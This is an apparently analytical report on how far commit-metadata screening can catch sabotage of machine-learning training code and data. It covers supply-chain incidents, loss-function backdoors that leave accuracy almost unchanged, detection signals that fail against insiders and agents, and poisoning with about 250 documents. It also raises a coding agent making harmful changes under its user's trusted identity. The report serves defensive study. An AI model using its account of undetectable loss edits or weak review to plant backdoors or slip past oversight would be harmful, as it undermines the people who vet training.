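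PyTorch's repository contained only the name of the dependency, which PyTorch's own developers had added for a good reason, and never the malicious code. Unlike the event-stream commit that added flatmap-stream, the commit that added this dependency was legitimate, so screening it would not have revealed an attacker who had not yet appeared. Someone claiming to be behind the package later said that it was security research and that they had deleted the data. PyTorch responded to the attack by renaming the dependency and reserving the new name on PyPI.

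The second case, in December 2024, involved Ultralytics, whose software recognises objects in images. An attacker exploited a weakness in the project's automated build system on GitHub. As a result, two official releases on PyPI contained a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. A few days later the attacker published two more malicious versions, apparently with a stolen publishing key.

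The source code in Ultralytics' main repository was clean because the harmful code entered during the package build. Users noticed that the published version did not match the source, which is the kind of mismatch that Dominic Tarr's proposal to compare packages with their public source is meant to find. The attacker had left odd pull requests on GitHub, but a tool that examines only accepted commits would have missed them.

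### How the cases compare with event-stream

| Case | Access | Motive | Where the harmful change was | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream | Maintainer's rights, given by the owner | Theft of bitcoin | Published package of a dependency | A warning message on users' machines |
| ByteDance, according to former colleagues | Intern's access to shared machines and code | Disputed | One commit, then installed software | A chance find on one machine, then login records |
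| Beijing deletion | Old login that still worked | Not reported | No code changed | Operations staff noticed and traced the command |
| Grok, February 2025 | Employee's access | A belief that it would help | System prompt | Users read the prompt |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unknown person who bypassed review | Not explained | System prompt | Users noticed strange answers |
| torchtriton | None within the project | Research, according to a person claiming responsibility | Package on a public registry | PyTorch learned of the package after about five days |
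| Ultralytics | A weakness in the build system, then apparently a stolen key | Cryptocurrency mining | Published package | Users found that it differed from the source |

The ByteDance case is the closest match to event-stream in terms of access, because in both cases someone who had been given a legitimate role used it to do harm. The motives may have been very different. The event-stream attacker needed Copay to keep working so that customers would keep money in it, so they had a strong reason to leave everything else alone. At ByteDance, by either account, the purpose was to stop someone's work from succeeding. A saboteur with that aim can't avoid causing symptoms, but may be able to pass them off as normal training problems.

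None of these discoveries came from commit metadata. People noticed a symptom, or a file or package that looked wrong, and worked backwards. This partly reflects which cases become public. Crashed training runs, missing files and bizarre answers attract attention, while a change that made a model slightly worse, or gave it a backdoor, might cause no visible trouble.

Most of the harmful changes were also in places commit screening does not cover: a package registry, a build system, or software already installed on a machine. The main exception is the alleged LlamaGen commit. If the colleagues' account is correct, it was in ByteDance's own repository, under its author's name, about four months before anyone suspected him.

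## Would a harmful change to training code look unusual in the commit log?

A harmful change to training code would often look normal in the commit log, because it can be as small as one altered number in a file that the person making the change edits every week. Metadata screening is more likely to catch harmful changes to the files around the training code, such as those that list dependencies or control the build, since these work much as they do in other software.

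The answer is mostly inference, because a search turned up no published test of whether metadata screening catches malicious commits in machine learning repositories. The trial on Tfjs by Soveizi and colleagues looked for unusual commits of any kind, and Gonzalez and colleagues tested Anomalicious on npm packages, Java projects and a text-editor add-on. Two of Anomalicious's developers had reason to expect machine learning to be different. Gonzalez, Zimmermann and Nagappan compared 5,224 AI and machine learning repositories with 4,101 others in *The State of the ML-universe*, and concluded that the field has "unique characteristics" that later research should take into account.

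### What people change in a machine learning project

The most detailed evidence comes from Bhatia, Eghan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Change Taxonomy for Machine Learning Pipelines*. They collected 1,346 GitHub repositories that implement published research and looked at their forks, the copies other people make to adapt the code or propose changes to it. They then read 917 commits from the forks, 539 that the original projects had accepted and 378 that had stayed in the forks.

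An existing scheme for classifying changes to ordinary software did not fully cover machine learning, so the researchers added nine kinds of change specific to it, including changes to data loading, parameters and model structure. The paper shows how common each kind was only in a chart, but it names documentation, bug fixes, model training and new features as the areas with the most changes. Three of those four could describe any software project. Changes to data handling and parameters were typical of the commits that stayed in forks, where people were adapting the code to their own problems. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) reports that the dominant kinds in repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, were training infrastructure, output data and project metadata.

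Popular machine learning projects have enough commit history to supply a baseline. *From Code Changes to Quality Gains* (2025) draws on a list of 3,340 highly rated projects with more than 3.7 million commits, or about 1,100 each, compared with about 1,570 each for the 100 npm projects in the Anomalicious test. Research repositories are more of a problem. Bhatia and colleagues, using 2019 data, found that only 9% of forks contained any changes and that about half the repositories had no modified fork. Many of these projects probably had only a few contributors, so a screening tool would have little to compare a new contributor against.

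### Settings files and training files

The sensitive-file rule suits projects where certain types of file are very important and rarely change. Anomalicious's default list includes .json, .yml and .toml files, but in machine learning projects these often hold experiment settings.

*A Configuration-First Framework for Reproducible, Low-Code Machine Learning* (2025) gives a typical example from software that locates radio devices. One file records how to divide the data, which models to try, how to measure success, and which hyperparameters to test. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as how strongly each error adjusts the weights. Researchers edit a file like this whenever they want to try something new, so a tool that treated it as sensitive would count routine edits as rule violations. This file ends in .yaml, a common alternative to .yml that is missing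 from the published default list. Two projects with identical settings could get different scores because they name their files differently.

The list also omits Python files and notebooks (documents that mix code with notes and results), although these usually contain the training logic. Bhatia and colleagues found that developers also often write hyperparameters, the settings that control training, directly into the code. In one harmless commit to a video-labelling project, someone changed the strength of a penalty on large weights from 0.00001 to 0.00000001, making it a thousand times weaker. In the metadata, an edit like this usually appears as one line removed and one line added. A metadata tool does not read the numbers, because they are part of the code.

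The default list is therefore almost the reverse of what training code needs. With six rules counted and a threshold of 0.33, a routine change to a .yml settings file raises an alert if it has just one other unusual feature, while a change to a Python training file must have two. Tian Keyu's former colleagues say he added code to LlamaGen that mixed random noise into a model's weights. That code would most likely have been in a Python file.

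### Why a small change cannot be an outlier

Anomalicious's test of two standard deviations applies to unusually small commits as well as large ones, but in practice only the upper limit matters.

Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 open-source repositories of all kinds. In the most recent period, the median commit without any sign of AI changed 21 lines. Together, these commits changed 1.9 billion lines, a mean of about 720 each. The mean is so much higher than the median because a few commits are enormous.

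A standard deviation can never be smaller than the gap between the mean and the median, so here it must be at least 699 lines. Two standard deviations below the mean is then a negative number of lines, so no commit can be small enough to count as an outlier. A large commit would have to change more than 2,100 lines, a hundred times the median, to count as one. Averages differ between projects, but the same thing happens wherever a few huge commits account for most of the lines changed.

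Machine learning projects produce large commits for innocent reasons. Bhatia and colleagues describe one that added 8,491 lines and deleted 3,813 because a program had regenerated some files, and another that added 11,755 lines across 27 files. Notebooks store results along with code, so rerunning one may change many lines even if the code stays the same. *Project smells* (2022) examined eight machine learning projects at the bank ING and found large files in the Git history of three, including training data and notebooks.

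*An Exploratory Study of Dataset and Model Management* (Toma and Bezemer, 2024) found that open-source applications kept data and model files larger than about 60 megabytes only in remote storage and downloaded them when needed. This keeps some extreme values out of the averages, but it also means that someone could replace a remote file without making a commit to the application's repository.

A size rule may still catch clumsy sabotage, or an attack that needs a lot of new code, like the advertising in minimap. It is poorly suited to catching sabotage of training, where the harm depends on which lines change and hardly at all on how many.

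### Files without a regular owner

An ownership rule works best when each part of a project has a regular maintainer, but experiments tend to change several parts at once. When one team in the study by Bhatia and colleagues added a demonstration with new data to an image-analysis project, the commit changed 12 pipeline files. Barrak, Eghan and Adams point out in *On the Co-evolution of ML Pipelines and Source Code* that stored data, models and pipelines have to stay consistent with one another and with the application's source code and tests. A researcher who changes one of them will therefore often have a good reason to edit files that colleagues wrote.

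The rule against changing mostly other people's files did not work well on ordinary software either. None of the eight malicious commits that Anomalicious caught broke it, but 16 of the 34 commits that Anomalicious flagged in AngularJS did. Twenty-nine of the 34 included a file that the author had never changed before. Researchers who move between experiments would probably change files for the first time at least as often as AngularJS developers.

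An insider may also own the relevant files. Someone who sabotages a data loader they wrote has the best possible ownership record, so the rule counts in their favour.

### Newcomers and rejected proposals

Contributor trust depends on a project having a stable core of people whose records are informative. *NICHE* (2023) reports that the comparison of AI repositories with others found significant differences between internal and external contributors, so thresholds borrowed from npm projects may not suit either group. Some of the smaller trust rules seem especially ill-suited to research code. For instance, a researcher who uploads a finished project in one day breaks the rule against making half or more of one's commits on a single day.

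Pull requests raise a similar difficulty. Anomalicious counts a rejected pull request against a commit, and an author breaks one of its seven trust rules if the project has rejected at least half of their pull requests. This is reasonable if rejection is rare, but the research projects that Bhatia and colleagues studied accepted 316 of the 607 pull requests they received from forks, or 52%. An earlier study of npm packages found an acceptance rate of 60%.

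With an acceptance rate of 52%, an honest contributor who makes two proposals has a 73% chance of having at least one rejected, assuming that the outcomes are independent and that every unaccepted proposal counts as a rejection. One rejection out of two breaks that trust rule, but the tool does not label a contributor untrusted on that basis alone. The research projects took a median of seven hours to decide, compared with about 28 hours for npm packages. A quick refusal may mean only that the owner did not want the feature.

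A rejected pull request is probably more informative inside a company, where colleagues usually discuss a change before anyone writes it. But employees can also approve pull requests, and an approved sabotage attempt leaves no rejection for the tool to count.

### Whose commit is it?

AI coding agents complicate all of these signals. These agents are language models that can edit files, run tests and commit the results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of the companies' new code.

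The same paper analyses open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, which are probably the closest public match for a lab's private training code. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests contained traces of AI use, which is a minimum because people can use AI without leaving a trace. Regular contributors were submitting a median of 183% more code than in early 2024, or nearly three times as much. Another 42 accounts had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, more than three a day. Bodkin and colleagues call these accounts "fleet operators" because they appear to run automated tools in bulk.

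The log often does not identify the agents. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) explains that an agent usually commits on a developer's behalf and may not disclose its involvement. If it does, the developer typically remains the author and the commit message lists the agent as a co-author. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), a project to produce a computer-checked mathematical proof, language models wrote all 2,778 commits. Git credited 2,314 of them to human accounts, and 1,990 had no sign of an agent in the author's name or the list of co-authors.

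An author's baseline in such a project mixes the person's own commits with those of any agents they have been running. The agents also inherit the person's trust label, so if one makes a harmful change, whether by mistake, because someone has manipulated it or for some reason of its own, the tool counts the user's years of good work in the agent's favor.

Conversely, a regular contributor can look new. The coding tool Aider adds its name after the author's, and *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found 25,215 commits by 355 developers labelled this way. Anomalicious tells contributors apart by name and email address, so it might treat a developer's Aider commits as the work of a second person with no history.

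### Can a tool tell agents and people apart?

Separate baselines for agents and people would solve part of the problem, but a tool would first have to tell their commits apart. Horikawa and colleagues tested how well detectors could do this after removing the signatures that agents leave. Their best detector had an AUC of 0.859, meaning it would rank a random agent commit above a random human commit 86% of the time. But agents made only about 6% of the commits, and at that share no more than a third of the commits the detector attributed to agents had originally carried an agent's signature. Some of the others may have been agent commits that never had a signature, so the share that agents actually made could be higher.

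Most of the detector's success came from message length and the size of the change. The median commit by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changed 60 lines, and its typical message had 73 words, compared with 21 lines and 10 words for people. The detector by Goyal and colleagues scores message length, so it might score an agent's first commits in a human project as very unusual and, some months later, do the same to a short human message. The difference in size would hardly affect Anomalicious, because it uses means, and the mean Claude Code commit changed about 635 lines, slightly fewer than the human mean.

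These habits change over time. The AUC for detecting GitHub's Copilot agent fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months, as fewer of its commits followed GitHub's standard merge template, though it later recovered. A software update can alter the commits of thousands of developers in the same week. A tool that looks for departures from habit could register this as a sudden change in everyone's behaviour.

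### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on unusually good records of how AI changed the habits of 802 developers at a business software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer by using AI. The firm met that target ten months later.

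| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Activity outside normal hours | 7% | 11% |
| Pull requests labelled as written by AI | Close to none | About 90% |
| Pull requests reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |

A tool calibrated to normal activity at this company in early 2025 would have been badly out of date a year later. A single company-wide adjustment would also have been wrong for most people, because the heaviest quarter of AI users ended up producing about three times as many pull requests, while light users produced no more than before. Managers increased their output the most, by about 86%, probably because AI let people who had written little code start contributing. A screening tool would have classified them as people with little commit history changing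 other people's files.

Nothing suggests that the extra code was malicious or even much worse than before. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise. Most alerts caused by the shift would therefore have been false. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer already had about twice as many pull requests to handle. If a tool had kept flagging the same share of pull requests, each reviewer would also have received about twice as many alerts.

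Unusual working hours would also have been a less reliable signal. They are one of the more intuitive signs of a stolen account, and they have some support beyond the PHP case. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) plots Jia Tan's commits by month and time of day, and the final backdoor commits form a separate cluster. At the company, the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%, while each developer was also producing twice as much. If those percentages hold for pull requests, the average developer was opening more than three times as many outside normal hours. He and colleagues examined these figures to see whether people were working longer, but agents left running overnight could produce the same pattern. As this becomes common, a commit at 3 a.m. will be weaker evidence that someone has stolen an account.

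Commit times can be misleading. Git records both when the author made a change and when it entered the repository. *Beneath the Mask* found that these times were about six months apart for Jia Tan's first commit to XZ Utils.

Rejected pull requests would also have become less informative. The share that the company merged fell from 91% to 85% while output rose, so unmerged pull requests increased from about two per developer per month to between six and seven. AI-written pull requests were about as likely to be merged as others by the same person in the same month, so higher volume accounted for much of the increase. He and colleagues do cite other studies in which projects accepted agents' proposals less often than people's.

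The company was not an AI lab. It gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, so these effects may be larger there than at most firms, though leading AI labs probably give their developers similar access.

### Where the signals do carry over

Much of every machine learning repository is ordinary software, and the evidence from npm is more relevant to that part. *From Code Changes to Quality Gains* filtered out commits in machine learning projects that touched no machine learning files. Bhatia and colleagues found 45 cases of adding, removing or updating a dependency among the commits that research projects had accepted from forks. An attack modelled on event-stream could be introduced as a dependency change, and a tool could flag it for the same reasons that Anomalicious flagged the original.

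The build system is similar. *Empirical Analysis on CI/CD Pipeline Evolution in Machine Learning Projects* (2024) studied changes to the files that tell a server how to build and test a project automatically. Experienced developers were more inclined to edit these files, so an edit by a newcomer would stand out somewhat. The assumptions behind ownership and trust seem to hold here. But the study also found that projects often changed the files unnecessarily, for example because they listed dependencies there directly, and these changes add noise.

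A company could also fix many of the faults in the default settings by naming its own sensitive files. Python projects commonly list their dependencies in requirements.txt or setup.py. Neither file has an extension on the default list, but adding both files would take a minute. A lab could also add the files that determine who must approve a change, and some of its training code, such as the part that filters data or computes the model's errors.

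Marking files as sensitive would work best for important files that seldom change. If researchers make daily edits to the file that computes errors, those edits will break a rule every day, and the tool will have the same problem it has with settings files. A mature system for training large models probably has many stable files, since a mistake in them could waste weeks of computing time, while an exploratory research project has fewer.

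A company can also identify who made a commit more reliably than a public project can. Git accepts whatever name a user's settings supply, and *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) notes that this information "is not cryptographically authenticated". A company can require employees to sign their commits with a cryptographic key, check those commits against its login records, and give each agent its own account. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that the makers of coding agents record an agent's involvement when it commits, since nobody can reliably work it out later. With such records, a tool could learn what each agent normally does and flag one that starts editing build files it has never touched before.

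These measures would make it harder to pass off a commit as someone else's and easier to notice an account or agent working outside its usual area. They would help much less against a researcher who makes a harmful edit, under their own name, to training code they normally maintain, because better records would only confirm who made the change.

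## If a change to training code is flagged, can a reviewer tell whether it is harmful?

A reviewer can sometimes tell whether a flagged change is harmful. If the author says that the change does not affect training results, a short test can often show whether that is true. If the author means to alter what the model learns, the reviewer has to judge whether the idea is sound, and sabotage can look like an idea that did not work out.

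Metadata screening only chooses which commits people review, so it depends heavily on whether reviewers can tell that a change is harmful. A tool that flagged every harmful change to training code would stop none of them if reviewers approved them all.

### Reading a formula

A maintainer who investigated event-stream's September commit could at least have found out in a few minutes how old flatmap-stream was and who had published it. Those facts were reason enough to ask questions.

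Suppose instead that the flagged commit changes a loss function, the part of the training code that scores a model's errors. For a language model, the usual score for one token (a word or part of a word) is

loss = −log p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Training averages this score over many tokens and adjusts the weights to bring the average down. The model learns whatever lowers the loss, so anyone who edits the loss function can change what the model learns.

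A reviewer can't look up a formula's age and owner in a registry, as they could for a software package. They have the changed lines, the author's explanation, and perhaps some test results that the author chose to supply. Researchers also often edit loss functions for good reasons, such as adding a penalty or giving some examples more weight. Anyone could see that the harmless commit found by Bhatia and colleagues made a penalty a thousand times weaker. Judging whether the weaker penalty was a good idea is much harder and requires information that isn't in the code.

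Ordinary malware is easier to recognise because, like event-stream's payload, it does things that the surrounding program doesn't need to do. *MalTotal* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 1,553 of about 120,000 repositories, most commonly for programs that stole login details or directly ran a harmful payload. Manual reviewers still rejected 502 of the alerts, most of which were for legitimate software that behaves much like malware, such as remote administration tools. A harmful loss function can be less conspicuous than ordinary malware because, like every loss function, it does arithmetic on the model's outputs.

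### A backdoor from the loss function alone

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov gave the first full account of this problem in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020). They showed that an attacker can backdoor a model by changing only the code that computes the loss, even if the training data is clean. They call the attack "blind" because the attacker never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model.

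They tried this on several kinds of model and compared each one's accuracy at its ordinary task with and without the backdoor.

| Ordinary task | Accuracy without backdoor | Accuracy with backdoor | Accuracy at the backdoor task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects, trained from scratch | 65.3% | 65.3% | 99% |
| Recognising objects, adapted from an existing model | 69.1% | 68.7% to 69.1% | 99% |
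| Reading two-digit numbers | 95.8% | 96.0% | 95% |
| Counting faces in a photo | 87.3% | 86.9% | 62% |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 91.4% | 91.3% | 98% |

The object recognisers labelled any picture containing the trigger as a hen. When triggered, the number reader added or multiplied the two digits, which could change the amount on a cheque, and the face counter identified particular people. The film review model gave a positive rating to almost any review that mentioned the director Ed Wood, so people could set off the backdoor without knowing it existed.

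A team that compared accuracy before and after the change would have seen almost no difference. The models were small by current standards (the film-review model had 82 million weights), so the exact figures may not apply to today's largest models. The difficulty probably remains, because tests of ordinary behaviour rarely include the trigger.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also defeated several methods for finding backdoors in finished models. Those methods were meant for people who distrust their data or whoever trained their model, so a company training its own model on its own data might see no reason to use them.

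The researchers were more hopeful about reading the code, writing that inspection and analysis can find backdoors of this type. They wanted their results to persuade developers to review every commit carefully. Their prototype added new calculations to the loss code, which an attentive reviewer would want the author to explain. But they did not ask any reviewers to look for the backdoor, so the paper does not show how often people would find it.

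They discuss two further defences. The first, certified robustness, is a family of techniques that guarantee a small change to an input cannot change the model's answer. This would protect against a trigger made of a few altered pixels, but not against one that is a real object in the scene or a name in a review.

The second defence, their own proposal, is a trusted computational graph. Training software keeps a record, called a graph, of the operations that lead from the model's input to the loss. Teaching a model a second, hidden task takes extra operations, which show up in the graph. An expert would check the graph once and sign it, and the software would then compare the actual graph with the signed copy at every step of training. The defence assumes that the attacker can alter the loss code but not the signed copy or the comparison.

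Checking against a signed graph should work best for code that rarely changes, because every legitimate change to the model's structure or loss also changes the graph, and an expert must then examine and sign the new one. An attacker could no longer make such a change unnoticed, but the expert would still have to decide whether the new operations were harmless.

### What the tests check

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in three of the most popular projects built on PyTorch (fairseq, transformers and fast.ai) checked the shape of the loss, meaning the number and arrangement of the values returned, but not the values themselves. A loss function that should return a single number therefore passes if it returns any single number. They note that GPU results vary with the hardware and with chance, which makes exact values awkward to test.

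Shape tests catch few of the errors that spoil training without causing a crash. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reproduced 20 real errors of this kind, and tools that check shapes caught one.

Newer tests do check values. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes a free library that runs up to 18 checks on a model and a single batch of data, usually in about a second. One check measures the loss of an untrained model, which can do no better than guess. If the model is choosing among C categories, its loss should start close to ln C, or about 6.9 for 1,000 categories, and a very different number suggests a mistake.

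The library caught 78% of the bugs that Gwardys planted in 191 models of kinds it had not been tuned on, compared with 40% for the checks in an older library. But only three of 28 real PyTorch bugs from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and three of 18 real errors from the collection by Jiang and colleagues, were of a kind that such a library could catch before training.

*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough system that Amazon uses. It takes the model's outputs during training, recalculates the loss with separate code, and compares the two values. It also plants a fault in a copy of the inputs and passes the training code only if the check catches that fault. This is very close to what the 2020 tests lacked. The system would expose a loss function that no longer matches the published recipe, whoever changed it and for whatever reason.

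However, the comparison needs an agreed right answer. Amazon mostly trains models released by other companies, and their recipes define the loss. When a researcher invents a new loss function, there is no independent version to compare it with, so a reviewer could only check that the code matches the researcher's own description.

### Mistakes that nobody was hiding

Accidental bugs suggest how much can go wrong in training code before anyone notices. In October 2024, developers corrected an error in one of the most basic calculations in language model training, three years after someone first pointed it out.

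The error concerned gradient accumulation, a way of saving memory. Instead of processing a large batch of texts at once, the software processes it in small groups and combines the results before it adjusts the weights. The outcome should be the same either way. But many programs averaged the loss within each group and then took the average of those averages, which is wrong if the groups contain different numbers of tokens. For two groups with total losses L₁ and L₂ and token counts m₁ and m₂, the two calculations are

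correct loss = (L₁ + L₂) ÷ (m₁ + m₂)

mistaken loss = ½ × (L₁/m₁ + L₂/m₂)

Suppose one group has 10 tokens with an average loss of 3, and the other has 90 tokens with an average loss of 2. The correct average is 2.1, but mistakenly averaging the two group averages gives 2.5, because each token in the short group then counts nine times as much as a token in the long one.

*Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), by Unsloth, which makes software for training language models, credits one developer with finding the problem in 2021 and another with rediscovering it in October 2024. The problem persisted even with more precise arithmetic, although many people had attributed it to the rounding that computers do when they add up many numbers. Unsloth traced it to the division, published a fix, and helped the AI company Hugging Face correct its widely used training software.

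A reviewer could easily have approved the faulty version, because averaging averages looks natural, the result has the right shape, and the model still learns. The code would have been identical if someone had introduced the same error on purpose.

Large, well-staffed projects also miss bugs in training code. In 2022 a group led by Hugging Face trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. To reduce communication, several GPUs each held a copy of certain weights, which should have stayed identical. A bug in a software library limited the size of the adjustments on only the first GPU, so the copies slowly diverged. Jiang and colleagues report that this went unnoticed for ten days, during which loss and accuracy looked normal. The developers found it while investigating something else, and then needed nine more days to repair the damage.

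Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model. Merging the mismatched copies raised the model's test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 training steps and by 4.7% after 4,000. They also collected 88 such silent errors from bug reports, forums and company accounts. About a third came from users' own code and another third from training frameworks, the general-purpose software that training code relies on. Hardware caused 12%.

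They then built a tool, TrainCheck, that infers rules from training programs known to work, for example, that certain copies of the weights should always match. It caught 18 of the 20 reproduced errors, each within one step of the fault taking effect. Monitors that tracked loss, accuracy and similar overall metrics caught two, both in models that had stopped learning altogether.

TrainCheck should catch a deliberate change that breaks one of its rules as well as it catches an accidental one. But it only detects calculations that go wrong, so it would miss an unwise choice such as a penalty set a thousand times too weak, which breaks no rule.

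The latest figures come from Wen and colleagues, who tested five recently released models on three training frameworks in September and October 2026. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed Amazon's checks for following the recipe and training stably. In one case, the training code left out the token that marks the end of a reply, so the model was not trained to stop. In another, the software loaded some weight matrices with their rows and columns swapped. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 but then fell as expected, and the run passed.

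Comparisons with an independent reference were the first to reveal 29 of the 32 silent problems. An AI agent that read the frameworks' code while preparing the tests spotted three of the 61 problems, including the swapped tables. The agent was not doing a full review, so this is a poor measure of what careful reading can achieve, but running the code and checking the numbers clearly found problems that reading had not.

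A reviewer may have a fair chance of recognizing harm in a flagged commit. Many honest bugs survive because nobody looks at the relevant line, and screening would direct someone to it. However, the people who wrote those bugs, unlike saboteurs, wanted others to find them and answered questions truthfully.

Accidental bugs also make it harder to identify an insider. If skilled developers regularly get averages wrong, a wrong average is poor evidence of sabotage. A reviewer can protect the model by rejecting a faulty change without deciding why the author made it. But a malicious author then loses very little and can try again.

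### Training the model again

A reviewer could learn what a change does by training the model with and without it, but for a large model this is too expensive to do routinely. BLOOM's training took roughly a million GPU-hours, so repeating it once would cost about $2 million at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. Teams therefore test changes on small models or for a few steps, although some faults appear only in the full model or after a long time.

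Even repeating the full training run might not show whether a change is harmful, because training is partly random. The order of the examples and the starting weights are usually random. Developers can keep these the same by giving the random number generator the same starting value, or seed, but GPUs may still add up numbers in a different order each time and round them slightly differently. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which identical training runs with fixed seeds differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points. The backdoors in the object recognisers lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so a reviewer could easily mistake such a drop for ordinary variation between runs.

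Comparing the progress of two runs has the same weakness. In an example from *TTrace* (2025), the loss of a faulty program stayed close to that of a correct one for many steps. Training software often stores numbers with few digits to save time and memory, and the resulting rounding errors are large enough to be hard to distinguish from the effects of a bug.

A difference between two runs may also come from a defective processor. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) describes GPUs that give wrong answers without triggering the usual hardware protections, in some cases only for particular training data. ByteDance finds these GPUs by replaying the exact workload and data that caused the errors, and has dealt with 40 incidents this way.

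Shorter and more exact comparisons avoid much of the expense. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpGuard*, who include researchers at ByteDance, align two training runs bit by bit, and the system can find the first operation whose result differs at all. Amazon's system compares a single step of training on the first few layers of a model. If g is the list of adjustments that the training code calculates and g_ref is the list from an independent version, their relative difference is

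s = ‖g − g_ref‖ ÷ ‖g_ref‖

A training step fails the check if s is more than four times the difference that rounding and chance alone produce. In the tests that Wen and colleagues examined, s was at most 3.44 times this difference for steps without a known defect, and at least 4.35 times for steps that had a known defect and failed the check. The second figure leaves out defective steps that passed, so it doesn't show how many defects the check would miss.

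These methods are well suited to a commit described as only tidying the code or making it faster. The results before and after should match, apart from rounding, and if they don't, the reviewer has a definite reason to reject the change. But many edits to training code are meant to change the results. When a researcher changes the loss function to improve the model, for example, the reviewer has to work out whether the results differ only in the way the researcher described.

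### Review by language models

Language models can read every change and do not get tired, and they already catch a good deal of ordinary malware. Lamb and colleagues report that Datadog's system was right about more than 99.3% of the pull requests in its test set. Accuracy is a flattering measure when most changes are harmless, so they also give a balanced accuracy of over 93.5%. This is the average of two figures, the share of malicious changes that the system caught and the share of harmless ones that it let through. If the company's false-positive rate of 0.03% applies to the same test set, a balanced accuracy of exactly 93.5% would mean

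(share caught + 99.97%) ÷ 2 = 93.5%

share caught ≈ 87%

The system may therefore have missed as many as one in eight malicious changes. The newer version did better. Doutre and colleagues report that it was 99.86% accurate on 690 changes and raised no false alarms, which means it missed one malicious change.

Datadog built the test set itself, partly from real attacks and partly from simulated ones. The simulated attacks it describes involve stolen passwords and keys, altered build jobs and widened access permissions. A model that is good at detecting these may be no better than a human reviewer at judging whether a change to a loss function is harmful.

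Other researchers have found lower detection rates. In *PRWeaver* (2026), the AI reviewers Claude Code and GitHub Copilot caught between 51% and 79% of the malicious changes, depending on the model and the test conditions. Stronger models are now available and may do better. Research code also seems difficult to review. In another 2026 study, neither frontier models nor people assisted by them reliably found flaws that researchers had planted in machine learning projects.

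A reviewer who rejects a malicious change also needs to identify what is wrong with it. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) introduces a test with 89 malicious pull requests and 50 harmless ones, which scores AI reviewers separately on rejecting malicious changes and on identifying the problem. The distinction matters for training code because it is full of odd but harmless choices. If an AI reviewer rejects a sabotaged loss function because of an unusual setting nearby, the person who submitted it can truthfully explain the setting, and a human colleague may then approve the whole change.

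## Can commit screening see poisoned training data?

Commit screening can sometimes show that a dataset changed and who changed it, but not whether the new version is poisoned. Training data usually sits outside the code repository, so a commit holds at most a short reference to it. Some changes to the data involve no commit.

### What a commit records about a dataset

Git, the program that keeps the commit history in most projects, handles very large files poorly, and the text for training a large language model can take up terabytes. Developers therefore usually store the data separately, and many link it to the code with a tool such as DVC (Data Version Control) or Git LFS (Large File Storage).

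DVC puts a small text file, called a pointer, in the repository in place of the data. The pointer lists the data's name, its size in bytes and its hash, a short string of characters calculated from the data. For a folder, it also lists the number of files. Changing a single letter of the data produces a completely different hash, so anyone who downloads the data can check that they have the exact version the pointer refers to. Git LFS works in much the same way.

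When a researcher replaces a dataset and updates its pointer, the commit modifies one file and two or three lines, however much the data has changed. Anomalicious would still record the author, time and message, but its counts of changed lines would not show the size of the change to the data. Its rule on sensitive files might happen to help. A Git LFS pointer keeps the name of the file it replaces, so a dataset saved as .json would count as sensitive. A DVC pointer ends in .dvc, which a project would probably have to add to the list of sensitive files itself. That would be worth doing if its datasets rarely change.

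Most training text also passes through filters, programs that decide which documents to keep. A one-line edit to a filter's cut-off can add or remove billions of words, but in commit metadata it looks like any other small edit to a code file. DVC can also record the size and fingerprint of a filter's output, which at least lets a reviewer see how much data the edit affected.

Other projects record less. If the training code only names a storage folder, anyone with write access to that folder can replace its contents without a commit. Some public datasets are little more than lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pages or pictures separately. The list can stay the same for years while page owners edit their content or let their domain names expire, which allows someone else to buy them.

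The version range in event-stream had a similar weakness, but a web address is even looser because it matches whatever the page now contains.

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance issued by the US National Security Agency with other US, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, treats this as a practical threat even from attackers with little money. It recommends that whoever compiles such a list attach a fingerprint to every item, and that users discard any download that no longer matches. Text that a company collects directly from the web has no trusted original to compare with. The size of a change is not a reliable sign of tampering either, because web pages have "no realistic bound on the delta between versions", according to earlier research quoted in the guidance.

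### 250 documents among billions of tokens

An attacker may need to change very little training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a backdoor into language models of every size tested.

Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but failed with 100.

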